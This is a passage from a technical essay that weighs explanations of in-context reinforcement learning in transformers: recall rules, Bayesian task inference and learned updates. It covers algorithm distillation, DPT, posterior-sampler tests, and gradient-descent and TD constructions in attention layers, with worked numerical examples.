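Marks anticipated this and added to his rule that the network should act less competently the more its context looks like a beginner's work. But matching the competence in the context would only preserve it. To improve, the network has to act somewhat better than its context, which is how Laskin and colleagues describe a policy improvement operator. The corrected rule therefore comes close to the behaviour it was meant to explain away.

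The mechanism could still be very simple. A network might head for the remembered goal with a probability that rises with the number of recent successes. Each success would then make the next more likely, and even a single run would improve gradually, without the network revising values or comparing plans. So gradual improvement rules out the bare recall rule, but not this probabilistic version of it.

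Another commenter raised the opposite puzzle. A transformer trained to imitate a whole course of learning should also reproduce the poor early play, yet it improves much faster than the algorithm it copies. The commenter suggested that copying the last good run may be such an easy heuristic that it skews the output, or that sampling at a lower temperature (which favours the likeliest actions) might favour good play because good play is more predictable. Part of the answer is that each actor also learned from the other actors' experience, so its record already shows unusually fast learning. The training procedure may also contribute. Excerpts start at random points in a history, so a nearly empty context is weak evidence that the actor is a beginner.

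### Keys, images and bandits

Key-to-Door needs a longer recall rule. The key and the door each give a reward of exactly 1, so the network can't use the size of a reward to identify which of the two it found. It also receives no signal that it is carrying the key. It has to check whether it has already received a reward in the current episode. If it hasn't, it has to go to where it found the first reward in earlier episodes, and if it has, it has to go to where it found the second. If earlier episodes show only the key's location, it has to fetch the key and then explore. A square that gave no reward before the agent had the key may still contain the door.

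There are several added conditions, but they all concern places and rewards. An agent can also take long detours and still earn the full 2. Two random squares on the grid are 5.9 steps apart on average, so an agent that knows both locations needs about 12 of its 50 steps, and never more than 32. A near-optimal return is therefore little evidence of how efficiently the network plans its routes.

Watermaze seems to demand more, since the agent sees images instead of coordinates. A commenter described it as a reasonably large environment in which the agent would have to find its way from a random starting point. Marks answered that the context probably spanned only one or two episodes, and that the network could still do well by returning to where the last successful episode ended. But Laskin and colleagues reset the agent to the centre of the map each time, which makes the task easier. If the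 agent also starts facing the same way, it can repeat the actions that worked before without recognizing any place. Otherwise the rule needs a way to turn views of the walls into something like a location, which is a substantial perceptual skill to learn but isn't reinforcement learning.

Repeating old actions would not be enough in the other environments. Key-to-Door starts the agent on random squares, and in Dark Room repeating a detour reduces reward. But each environment had its own transformer, so the networks may not all have learned the same rule.

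The hidden quantity can also be what each action does. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a Dark Room variant in which the start and goal stay in opposite corners while the meanings of the five actions are shuffled in one of 120 ways. Remembering the goal's location wouldn't help, since it never changes, but repeating a successful sequence of actions or looking up what each action did last time would still work.

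The recall rule has the most trouble explaining the bandit experiment, which looks like an exception to Marks's claim that his complaint applied equally to the paper's other experiments. When arms pay out only some of the time, one reward does not identify the best arm. An arm that pays 20% of the time may happen to pay on the first pull, and an agent that then sticks with it will miss another that pays 90% of the time. The source algorithm, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), tracks each arm's average payout and adds a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. The transformer distilled from it did nearly as well as UCB, even after the researchers had moved the good arms from mostly odd to mostly even positions. The transformer was probably keeping some kind of tally, which task inference or a learned update would explain better than recall. The Dark Room network may still have relied on recall, because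 it was a separate network and its task involved learning routes, which a bandit does not have.

### Improvement without a learning algorithm in the data

If the transformer improves because it has copied a reinforcement learning algorithm, it should matter that such an algorithm produced the training data. In their noise distillation experiments, Zisman and colleagues generated the data without one, by gradually reducing the share of random actions (ε). In the two grid environments, the underlying policy was an oracle, a program that knew where the goal was and moved there, so the data recorded no learning. The oracle acted without noise for the last tenth of the data.

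Transformers trained on these records still improved by trial and error. In Dark Room, Zisman and colleagues trained a transformer on 65 goals, and it learned to find the other 16. It also learned to handle new tasks in Key-to-Door.

The oracle's moves depend only on the goal's location and chance, not on rewards or anything else in its history, so it isn't an algorithm as Laskin and colleagues define one. The transformer isn't given the goal's location, so to predict the oracle's next move it has to infer the location from the context, where rewards are strong evidence. A network can therefore learn to improve from rewards by imitating an oracle that ignores them, so improvement at test time doesn't prove that training has distilled a reinforcement learning algorithm.

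The improvement in these data was also very slow. In the schedule that worked best on Key-to-Door, ε fell by about seven millionths per step. Over 500 steps this comes to 0.35 percentage points, far too little to detect amid random actions, so it seems unlikely that the transformer extrapolated from progress in its context. It could have predicted well by estimating only the goal's location and the current noise level. However, the pace of the schedule did affect the results, which the recall rule alone does not explain.

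Zisman and colleagues then kept some of the noise until the end, so that the data contained no good policy at all. The transformers still outperformed the best policy they had seen:

| Environment | Best policy in the data | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

This apparently strong evidence of optimization may have a simpler explanation. If half of all actions are chosen at random from five options, the intended action still has a probability of 0.6, while each of the others has only 0.1. A network that favors the most likely action filters out most of the noise. It would then go straight to the goal without having been shown a direct route or evaluated any route.

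The gains also shrank when the data became poor enough. In Key-to-Door, a policy with an average return of 0.6 seldom reached the door, and the transformer trained on its records also struggled to find it. With a policy that averaged 0.3, the transformer learned only to collect the key. These networks seem to have learned the routine in their data, since a general reward-seeker would have kept looking for a second reward. This fits recall and task inference better than a general learned update.

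None of this shows how a transformer trained on real learning histories works. Two networks can earn similar scores by different means, and a model may learn something from A3C histories that it would not learn from fading noise. One of Marks's commenters saw no need to favour the simpler explanation. The commenter argued that generative models are fairly good at simulating agents, including agents that do some optimizing, so they should be able to learn a rough copy of a reinforcement learning algorithm. The commenter therefore didn't find the paper surprising, and would not have changed their mind much even if it had clearly shown a model learning a good algorithm. But even if a model could learn such an algorithm, the training data may not have required it to, and noise distillation is evidence about what the data required.

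### Building recall in by hand

If recall explains most of the improvement, then giving a network a built-in recall mechanism should help it a lot. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues tried this in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), using a fixed attention pattern that finds earlier points in the context that match the most recent steps and passes on what came next. On Key-to-Door, the modified network came close to optimal after training on 100 goals, with up to 27 times less data than the original method required. Ordinary algorithm distillation levelled off well below that on the same data. The pattern also helped with images, once a separate network had converted them into codes that could match exactly.

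This suggests that matching and copying make up much of what a distilled transformer otherwise has to learn from data. The rest of the network still has to tell successes from failures, because the fixed pattern copies both. With only ten training goals in Dark Room, neither version generalized.

Schmied and colleagues also built the preference for success into their system. At test time, it searches its stored experience and scores each stretch by its similarity to the present situation plus the return of the episode it came from. The transformer then uses the best match to choose an action. This is close to a hand-written recall rule, although the final choice of action is still learned. The system beat algorithm distillation on Dark Room and Key-to-Door grids of three sizes, with a context of 50 to 100 steps, while algorithm distillation had two whole episodes. The same transformer without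 the store did not improve in Dark Room. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the store keeps everything the agent has experienced, while an ordinary context loses older experience.

A recall mechanism is evidently enough for these grids, and Schmied and colleagues concede that it is unclear how much such agents learn to learn and how much they copy from their context. They also tested their system and algorithm distillation on simulated robots and video games, where an agent can usually tell the task from its observations. Neither method improved from episode to episode on held-out tasks. They suspect that their training tasks were too few and too similar, and they note that a network trained only to predict actions cannot learn how useful an action is.

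A similar doubt has arisen about language models, which can get better at a task when their prompt contains earlier attempts with scores. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) tested this with only raw attempts and rewards in the prompt, and concluded that the process is closer to ordinary in-context learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. The rewards had only a weak effect. A Dark Room agent could not succeed if reward affected it so weakly, because reward is its only clue to the goal.

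## Are these models doing Bayesian inference over a family of tasks?

Task inference handles bandits more naturally than the recall rule does. An agent that knows the task family can start with a probability for each possible task and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as rewards come in. Algorithm distillation doesn't directly require this inference, since the transformer only has to predict the source algorithm's actions. But the best predictions often depend on things the context doesn't show, sometimes including the task.

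### What minimizes the loss

Take one particular context x, which ends with the current observation o, and suppose that it occurs many times in the training data. Let q(a) be the share of cases in which the source algorithm then takes action a. If the transformer gives this action the probability p(a), its average loss on x is

−Σₐ q(a) log p(a) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) measures how unpredictable the source is, and the transformer can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures the mismatch between q and p. It is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise, so the transformer does best by matching the source's frequencies.

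The source acts on its current policy, which depends on its weights, and these in turn reflect the task and how long the source has practised it. Write z for this whole hidden state. The best prediction is then

p*(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) π_z(a | o)

where π_z(a | o) is the probability that a source in state z takes action a, and P(z | x) is the probability of that state given the context. In words, the optimum averages the source's action probabilities over all its possible hidden states, and gives more weight to states that the context makes more likely.

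Suppose that half of all contexts come from beginners, who pick among five actions at random. A quarter come from trained agents that have found a goal to the right, and a quarter from trained agents that have found one to the left. Trained agents move towards their goal with probability 0.8 and take each of the other four actions with probability 0.05. With an empty context, the best forecast gives a move to the right a probability of 0.31. After two moves to the right, the probability that the context comes from an agent with a goal to the right rises from 0.25 to 0.89, and the forecast for a third such move is 0.73, even though the context has shown no rewards.

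### If the whole history is visible

The model doesn't need Bayesian inference when the context contains the complete history and this history fixes the source's action probabilities. Every hidden state that fits the context then gives the same probabilities, so averaging over these states changes nothing, and the optimal model is the source algorithm itself. UCB is an example, because its next pull depends only on earlier pulls and their rewards. It doesn't compute a posterior over bandits, so a model can copy it perfectly without computing one.

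Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, proved a general version of this result. They distinguish the algorithm that generates the record from an "expert" that supplies the actions to predict, and show that training leads towards the expert's average behaviour given the visible record. In algorithm distillation, the two are the same algorithm. The total reward of the trained network then differs from that of the source by at most

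c T² (√(log(N·T/δ)/n) + √ε)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of training histories, T is the number of steps in each, and c is a constant. N is the covering number, which is roughly how many distinguishable algorithms the network could represent, and ε measures how far the best of them falls short of the source.

The guarantee assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss, that test tasks come from the same distribution as training tasks, that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that the source's actions depend only on the visible record. Even when these assumptions hold, the bound is loose. Total reward can't exceed T, so the bound is informative only when n is larger than about T² times the logarithm. A test of 1,000 Dark Room episodes has 20,000 steps, so T² is 400 million, but Laskin and colleagues had 2,000 histories. The theorem therefore doesn't explain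 why their experiments worked, although real errors can be far smaller than the worst case. It does establish that training pushes the network towards imitating the source. As Lin and colleagues point out, more histories won't make the copy any better if the source performs badly.

### What the context leaves out

The navigation experiments violate the assumption about the visible record. The context omits earlier episodes. It also omits the experience of the other 99 actors or, in the thinned single-actor histories, nine of every ten episodes. The source has therefore learned more about the task than the context shows, so the best prediction has to average over what the source might have learned.

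In an extreme case, the source has found the goal entirely through experience missing from the record. The best prediction then assigns probability to moves towards every goal that is still possible, in proportion to how likely each goal is. An agent that samples its actions from this prediction behaves much like a posterior sampler. The optimum for algorithm distillation can therefore be anywhere from a faithful copy of the source to something close to posterior sampling, depending on how much of the source's experience the record omits.

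The formula above also bears on the claim that accurate prediction requires a policy improvement operator, because it has no separate improvement step. The predictor estimates how far the source agent has progressed in training and averages the policies that sources have at that point. Since agents later in training tend to be better, this average can be better than the behaviour in the context. A network that predicted optimally would therefore fit both descriptions, as a policy improvement operator and as a predictor that averages over source policies.

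The average can lead to mistakes at test time, when the moves in the context are the network's own. During training, the moves came from the source, and they were evidence about the task because the source may have had hidden knowledge. Even an ideal predictor of learning histories would therefore treat its own random moves as those of a better-informed agent. In the example with two goals, a network that happened to move right twice would predict a third move to the right with probability 0.73, although nothing suggests that there is a goal on that side. Rewards, or their absence, can correct the mistake later.

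### Predicting the best action instead

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) avoids the problem by changing what the transformer predicts. Its decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) learns from examples with three parts: a record D of interactions with some task, a state s, and the action a* that is optimal in that state. The record can come from random play, a learning algorithm or an expert. The network M minimizes −log M(a* | s, D), summed over all prefixes of D. At test time it starts with an empty record, samples each action from its predictions, and adds each episode to the record.

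By the same reasoning, the best prediction for an action is the probability, given the record, that it is optimal. In a bandit, sampling from these probabilities is exactly Thompson sampling, which draws a task from the posterior and takes its best arm, and so selects each arm with the probability that it is best. DPT therefore explores without any instruction to do so, sometimes trying arms other than the most probable one as long as the record leaves some doubt about which is best.

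Lee and colleagues proved the equivalence under two main assumptions. The first is that the trained network matches the training distribution exactly. The second, which they call compliance, is that the actions in the record depend only on what the record shows, not on hidden knowledge of the task. Recordings of experts who already know the task violate this assumption. Compliance rules out the confusion about the network's own moves. It also means that, in theory, the algorithm that produced the records doesn't matter, as long as the records cover the same possibilities.

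Tasks with several steps need a further change. Suppose an agent knows that the goal in Dark Room is in one of two opposite corners. If it draws a new hypothesis at every step, it may head for one corner and then the other, and reach neither. Posterior sampling avoids this by drawing one hypothesis for the whole episode. In the theorem, the network can do the same because its input also includes the states visited and actions chosen in the current episode. The version that Lee and colleagues tested leaves out this history, so outside bandits it only approximates posterior sampling.

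### Two arms and six pulls

A bandit with two arms shows how specific these predictions are. Each arm pays out with an unknown probability, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first. Arm A has won three times in four pulls, and arm B once in two. By Bayes' rule, the probability densities for the two payout rates are now

A: 20x³(1 − x)  B: 6y(1 − y)

The probability that B's rate is below x is 3x² − 2x³. The probability that A is the better arm is therefore

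∫₀¹ 20x³(1 − x)(3x² − 2x³) dx = 20(3/6 − 5/7 + 2/8) = 5/7

Posterior sampling picks A with probability 5/7, or about 71%. This probability is the same for all 120 possible orders of the six pulls, because the calculation uses only the numbers of wins and losses.

A network distilled from UCB should always pick B after these six pulls. With the common bonus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number on the arm in question, A scores 0.75 + 0.95 = 1.70 and B scores 0.50 + 1.34 = 1.84. B gets the larger bonus because UCB has tried it less often. The other network would usually choose A after the same pulls, yet both networks would be optimal for their own training objectives.

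### How DPT behaved in experiments

Lee and colleagues trained DPT on bandits with five arms, whose average rewards ranged from 0 to 1. Over 500 pulls, DPT's regret (the reward it missed by not always pulling the best arm) matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. This held even when rewards were more or less noisy than in training.

A second bandit experiment gives better evidence of task inference. The arms shared a hidden linear structure, so a reward from one arm also gave information about the others. The training records came from a form of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. DPT nonetheless learned to exploit it, clearly outperformed the algorithm behind its records, and came close to a specialized method that was given the structure in advance. An agent with a good prior over the task family would naturally do this, but a recall rule can't, because it would only return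 to arms that had already given rewards.

In a 10×10 Dark Room, Lee and colleagues gave DPT records of random play with an average return of 1.1, and DPT scored 61.5 on goals it had not seen in training. If the record included a visit to the goal, the agent went straight there. Algorithm distillation did worse with such records, which makes sense because it learns to predict a policy somewhat better than the one in its context, not the best one available. DPT also did better when both methods used the same PPO training data. However, the Dark Room results are weaker evidence of inference than the linear bandit results, because an agent that only recalled where the reward was would also go straight to it.

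### Earlier networks that matched Bayesian agents

The idea that such training produces Bayesian behaviour predates both methods. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough to have known optimal solutions. The networks learned the bandits from reward, so the paper compared them with the Gittins index, which maximizes expected return, rather than with posterior sampling. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents.

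Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the recurrent network and the Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent that predicts coin flips needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers trained small auxiliary networks to translate the recurrent network's memory into such a summary, and the summary into the memory. Translating the memory into the summary preserved the agent's outputs very well. Translating the summary into the memory sometimes failed, probably because heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but can leave the recurrent network in different states.

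In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could translate the internal states of even untrained networks fairly accurately. They suspect that a large random network gives nearly every input history its own state, so a translator can recover the counts although the network never computed them. Finding a Bayesian summary in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

### Two tests for a posterior sampler

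Chen and colleagues found that DPT reacts to the order of pulls. They count a network as a posterior sampler if some prior over tasks and some fixed rule for choosing actions given a task together reproduce its action probabilities. Any such network must pass two tests.

One is sufficient-statistic invariance, which means that two records with the same relevant totals must give the same action probabilities. For ordinary bandits with Gaussian or yes-or-no rewards, those totals are the number of pulls and the sum of rewards for each arm, so all 120 orders of the six pulls must give the same probabilities.

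The other is the martingale property, which requires that the network's probabilities don't drift on average when it extends the record with outcomes drawn from its own predictions. An agent that could predict such a drift would not be using its present information properly. In the example, the probability of picking A is 0.714. If the agent pulls A, its predicted chance of winning is 2/3. A win would raise the probability of picking A to 0.774, and a loss would lower it to 0.595. The average is 2/3 × 0.774 + 1/3 × 0.595 = 0.714, the starting value.

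This second test needs a network that can predict rewards as well as actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants of DPT. DPT′ predicts the optimal action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling, which makes it the closest of the three to algorithm distillation. All the networks were small, with four layers and 32-dimensional embeddings, and were trained on at least 80,000 bandits.

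To test invariance, the researchers altered the records in two ways that left the totals unchanged. They either sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward or replaced each arm's rewards with their average plus random noise that summed to zero. Each test compared action probabilities before and after the change on 5,000 new bandits. Each test of the martingale property used 5,000 continuations of a single record. The table shows how many tests rejected the hypothesis that the model is a posterior sampler at the 5% level.

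| Network | Invariance tests failed | Martingale tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | not testable |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Thirteen of the 15 tests failed. The two exceptions, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, both involved yes-or-no rewards and records that GDPT had collected itself. On Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret still stayed very close to that of Thompson sampling.

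Chen and colleagues then checked whether sensitivity to order explained the failures. They removed the information about position from DPT and DPT′, let every part of the record attend to every other, and averaged the result, so the order of the pulls could no longer matter. Sorting then had no effect, as intended. But the networks still failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test. (GDPT can't have this design, because it would see the answers it has to predict.)

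### Significant, but how large?

Many of the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but with 5,000 samples even a tiny deviation can produce a very small p-value. Suppose that sorting changes the probability of an arm by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average is then about seven standard errors from zero, and the p-value is around 10⁻¹². An agent with a deviation this small would be a posterior sampler for most practical purposes. Chen and colleagues tabulate the p-values but show the size of the deviations only in plots. The tests can also miss large changes that cancel out across bandits, because they measure only the average shift.

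The altered records are also very unlike the training data. By chance, rewards would almost never go hundreds of pulls without falling. The replacement noise had a standard deviation of about 0.58, while the true rewards varied by 0.3. A real posterior sampler would ignore both changes, but little in training would have taught the networks to do so. Their failure on these records shows that they did not learn a general Bayesian procedure, but it does not show how closely they follow one on ordinary records.

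Sensitivity to order can even be rational, because a Bayesian agent that thought the payout rates might drift would give recent pulls more weight. The invariance test assumes that the network treats those rates as fixed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about DPT depends on such an assumption, though they argue that their two variants satisfy it by design.

The martingale test doesn't need this assumption, but it seems biased against DPT′. DPT′ learns to predict the reward of the best arm, and the test adds these predictions to the record as if they were results of ordinary pulls. In the two-armed example, A wins two thirds of the time on average, but 72% of the time when it is the better arm. The test would therefore give even an ideal DPT′ overly good results, and the network's probabilities would drift. GDPT avoids this problem because it learned to predict ordinary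 rewards, so its 78 failures are more informative.

These findings apply only partly to algorithm distillation. GDPT imitates a learning algorithm, as a distilled transformer does, but the algorithm it imitates is a posterior sampler. A distilled copy of A3C should be sensitive to the order of episodes. Four episodes with returns of 0, 0, 16 and 17 suggest that the agent has just found the goal, while the reverse order suggests something quite different about its current weights. A perfect predictor would respond to this difference and so fail the invariance test. Distilled transformers also don't predict rewards, so applying the martingale test would require changing the network. All these results also come from bandits, whereas the best-known results on algorithm distillation come from navigation.

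### Inference over which tasks?

The claim that these networks infer which training task they are facing has a more basic problem. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on 80 Dark Room goals and held out 20. A strict Bayesian whose prior covered only the 80 would give each of the others zero probability, whatever rewards it received, yet DPT found them. Distilled transformers also reached held-out goals in other Dark Room experiments. If these networks do infer the task, their implicit prior must be broader than the list of tasks they trained on.

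*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied this gap in a setting without actions or rewards. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The transformer received up to 16 examples, each with an input x and an output y = w·x plus noise, and had to predict the next output. The researchers drew a fixed set of M training tasks at random and varied M.

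This setting has two natural benchmarks. The best predictor for the training tasks compares the examples with each of the M stored lists and averages the lists, giving list i a weight proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The best predictor for all possible tasks is ridge regression, which fits a new list to the examples and keeps its numbers from growing too large. It doesn't need to store any tasks.

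With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor with the stored lists and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of more training data per task changed at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000). Below the threshold, more data brought the transformer closer to the predictor with the stored lists. Above it, more data brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though the stored lists would have given a lower training loss.

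The behaviour above the threshold, which Raventós and colleagues call non-Bayesian, is non-Bayesian only with respect to the tasks in the training data. Ridge regression is itself the exact Bayesian answer if all lists are assumed possible and small numbers more likely than large ones. More importantly, training did not find the minimum of the loss. Formulas for the optimum, including the one for algorithm distillation, describe where training would end up with perfect optimization and unlimited capacity. Real networks can end up elsewhere, and here that made them better at new tasks. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold, and larger networks raised it, so the number of training tasks alone does not determine whether a network learns the solution that works on new ones.

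### One behaviour, several mechanisms

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied how a network carries out these two kinds of prediction. They trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by K different Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The networks went through four phases, depending on K and the length of training, and in each phase their predictions matched a different Bayesian predictor. Two of these predictors used only how often each symbol occurred, and the other two also used which symbol followed which.

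When there were few chains, the network learned to recognize them. It summarized the pairs of neighbouring symbols in one vector, which represented the probabilities of the stored chains. When Gibson and colleagues transplanted this vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the predictions switched to those of the first chain. With many chains, the network stored none of them and instead formed an induction head, a learned version of the match-and-copy pattern that Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues had built in by hand.

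The switch came at about 94 chains. Near this number, some networks soon developed an induction head and others never did, though they had the same data and differed in their random starting weights. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a race between the two circuits. When they slowed the growth of the induction head, the switch moved to about twice as many chains. When they sped up memorization by supplying the identity of the chain, it moved to about ten times as many. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, a network could first generalize and then, with more training, fall back on memorized chains.

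They also showed, in a simplified model, that the circuit for recognizing chains can generalize optimally if it has the right proportions. Two different mechanisms can therefore produce the same ideal predictions. These transformers only predicted symbols, without actions or rewards, so the thresholds don't transfer to Dark Room, but inferring a mechanism from behaviour is difficult there too.

In the two-armed bandit, a network could arrive at the same behavior in several ways. Six pulls can produce 4,096 different ordered records but only 84 different sets of totals, so a network could pick A with probability 5/7 by looking up one of 84 stored answers. It could also approximate the integral, or draw a payout rate for each arm and compare the two. Drawing and comparing rates comes closest to generating candidates and evaluating them, as the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires, while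 a lookup table does neither. For five arms and 500 pulls, a complete table would be impossibly large, so a network would need some shortcut, but many different shortcuts would work.

Task inference and a learned update can even be the same computation. The formula that forecast rain with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) also gives the estimate m of an arm's payout rate after k wins in n pulls. If the next pull gives reward r (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), the new estimate is

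m + (r − m)/(n + 3)

For arm A, m is 4/6 after four pulls, and a loss lowers it to 4/7. This has the form of a standard reinforcement learning update, in which an agent moves its current estimate part of the way towards the reward.

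## Can a transformer carry out reinforcement learning updates, and does training find them?

Keeping a running estimate of one arm's payout requires updating only a single number, whereas A3C adjusts the values of many squares and the probabilities of many actions, often because of a reward that arrives several moves later. If a learned update explains why the distilled transformer improves, its forward pass must do something similar.

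Three claims about a reinforcement learning update are easy to confuse. The update is *possible* if some setting of a transformer's weights would perform it, *reachable* if training produces such weights, and *present* if a particular network has them. Researchers can prove that an update is possible by writing down suitable weights, but this doesn't show that training would produce them.

### One attention layer, one gradient step

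The clearest results concern linear regression, which involves no actions or rewards. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that a single layer of linear attention can perform one step of gradient descent. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and weights each position by the dot product of its key and the query.

Suppose the context holds N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the network has to predict y for a new input x. The regression loss is

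L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One gradient step from w = 0 with learning rate η gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for the new input becomes

w₁·x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The right-hand side is linear attention, with x as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the yᵢ as values. The layer computes the prediction that w₁ would make without explicitly computing w₁.

Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), which lie on the line y = 3x. With a learning rate of 0.2, the gradient step gives w₁ = 0.1 × (3×1 + 6×2) = 1.5, which predicts 6 for a new input of 4. In the attention layer, the new input matches the two keys with strengths 4 and 8, and the output is 0.1 × (3×4 + 6×8), also 6. The right answer is 12, so more steps are needed. The same layer can subtract the new predictions from the stored targets, leaving 1.5 and 3. A second layer of the same kind then adds 0.1 × (1.5×4 + 3×8) = 3, and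 a third adds 1.5. The prediction goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5, with each layer halving the remaining error, as further gradient steps would.

### What training found

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples of ten numbers. The loss measured only the error of the final prediction. On 10,000 new problems, the trained layer's predictions nearly matched those from one gradient step at the best learning rate.

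The researchers also compared the weights by correcting for scale and then averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones. The resulting layer had the same loss as either original layer. On inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer did as badly as gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. A network using some other good regression method would be unlikely to fail in the same way.

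There is also a theoretical reason to expect this result for a single linear layer. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that such a layer cannot do better on linear regression than one gradient step.

Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent. Their behaviour fitted a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, replacing xⱼ with (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ, where the columns of X are the inputs. This shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, which speeds up learning along the others. With five layers, the fit needed ten adjustable numbers, so it is weaker evidence than the one-layer match. Networks with softmax attention also resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

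### From regression to sequences and language

These networks had trained on regression problems given in the context, so they could succeed only by learning in context. In the follow-up *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained networks only to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest sequences, a hidden linear rule turned each state into the next, so a good predictor had to estimate the rule from the states so far.

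One-layer linear networks again learned a gradient step almost exactly. Standard softmax transformers first learned to copy each state into the position after it, which put an input and its outcome side by side, as the gradient construction requires. From the second layer on, the researchers could replace a softmax attention layer with a linear one with little loss in performance if the states had enough dimensions. As the context grew, the error of a seven-layer transformer also fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformer, which makes the match more impressive, but it is still only a match in performance. Simple decoders could also read the next state more accurately from later layers, but Mikulik and colleagues had shown that decoders can succeed even on untrained networks.

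The 2023 paper calls this mechanism a mesa-optimizer, a label that others dispute. Whether language models use the same mechanism is more doubtful. In 2022 von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that language models learn in context by similar means, though they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. A year later they restricted their explanation to "the settings we have considered", which were small networks predicting vectors of numbers. Language models may also use induction heads, which find an earlier match and copy what followed it. This works badly for vectors with many dimensions because close matches are rare, so the experiments favoured fitting a rule. Copying is far more useful in ordinary text, which is full of exact repetitions.

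When von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence-trained networks regression examples, performance briefly got worse before it improved. This happened because the networks were pairing every element with the next, including the answer to one example with the unrelated input that followed. Other researchers had observed the same dip in language models, which suggests a link, although it could have another cause there.

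### Temporal-difference learning, layer by layer

In regression, each example comes with its correct answer. An agent estimating the value of a square has no such answer, because the value depends on rewards it has yet to receive. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the agent's own estimate for the next square instead. If φ(s) is a list of numbers describing state s, and the estimated value is w·φ(s), one update over n recorded moves is

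w ← w + (α/n) Σⱼ δⱼφ(sⱼ), with δⱼ = rⱼ + γw·φ(s′ⱼ) − w·φ(sⱼ)

Here α is the step size and s′ⱼ is the state that followed sⱼ. The TD error δⱼ is positive when a move turned out better than expected and negative when it turned out worse.

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) found weights with which each layer of a linear-attention transformer performs exactly one temporal difference (TD) update. The input has a column for every recorded move, containing the features of the state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. Within these columns, each layer changes only the reward entry, replacing it with the TD error under the new estimate, which the next layer uses for its own update. A final column holds the state being evaluated and accumulates the negative of its estimated value.

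A corridor with two squares, A and B, shows how credit for a reward moves between states. The agent gets no reward for moving from A to B and a reward of 1 for moving from B to the goal. The discount factor γ is 0.9, each square has its own feature, and each update moves a value halfway to its target.

| Layers completed | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
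| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The values of A and B approach 0.9 and 1. The reward affects B in the first layer and A only in the second, so credit moves back one step per layer when each square has separate features.

Lin and colleagues had also constructed transformer weights that perform reinforcement learning algorithms, but Wang and colleagues object that these are overly complicated and that there is no evidence any training produces them. To test whether training produces their own TD construction, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network only to predict values on random versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem. After 4,000 tasks, the network's weights, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched the construction, although the same architecture could also have implemented a rival method called residual gradient. Variety across tasks mattered here too, since TD learning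 did not emerge when either the features or the transition probabilities stayed the same.

Their proof is more limited than their experiment. It covers one layer and shows that if the weights enter a certain family, which includes those for TD learning, the average training update will keep them there, but it doesn't show that they enter it. A network that performs TD learning in this way also only estimates how good a fixed policy is, without improving it.

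### Updates that improve a policy

Liang and Lai (2026) took this further step with two standard algorithms in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*. SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, estimates the values of state-action pairs. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, so better estimates change its behaviour. They use the semi-gradient version, which treats the estimate for the next pair as fixed when calculating the update.

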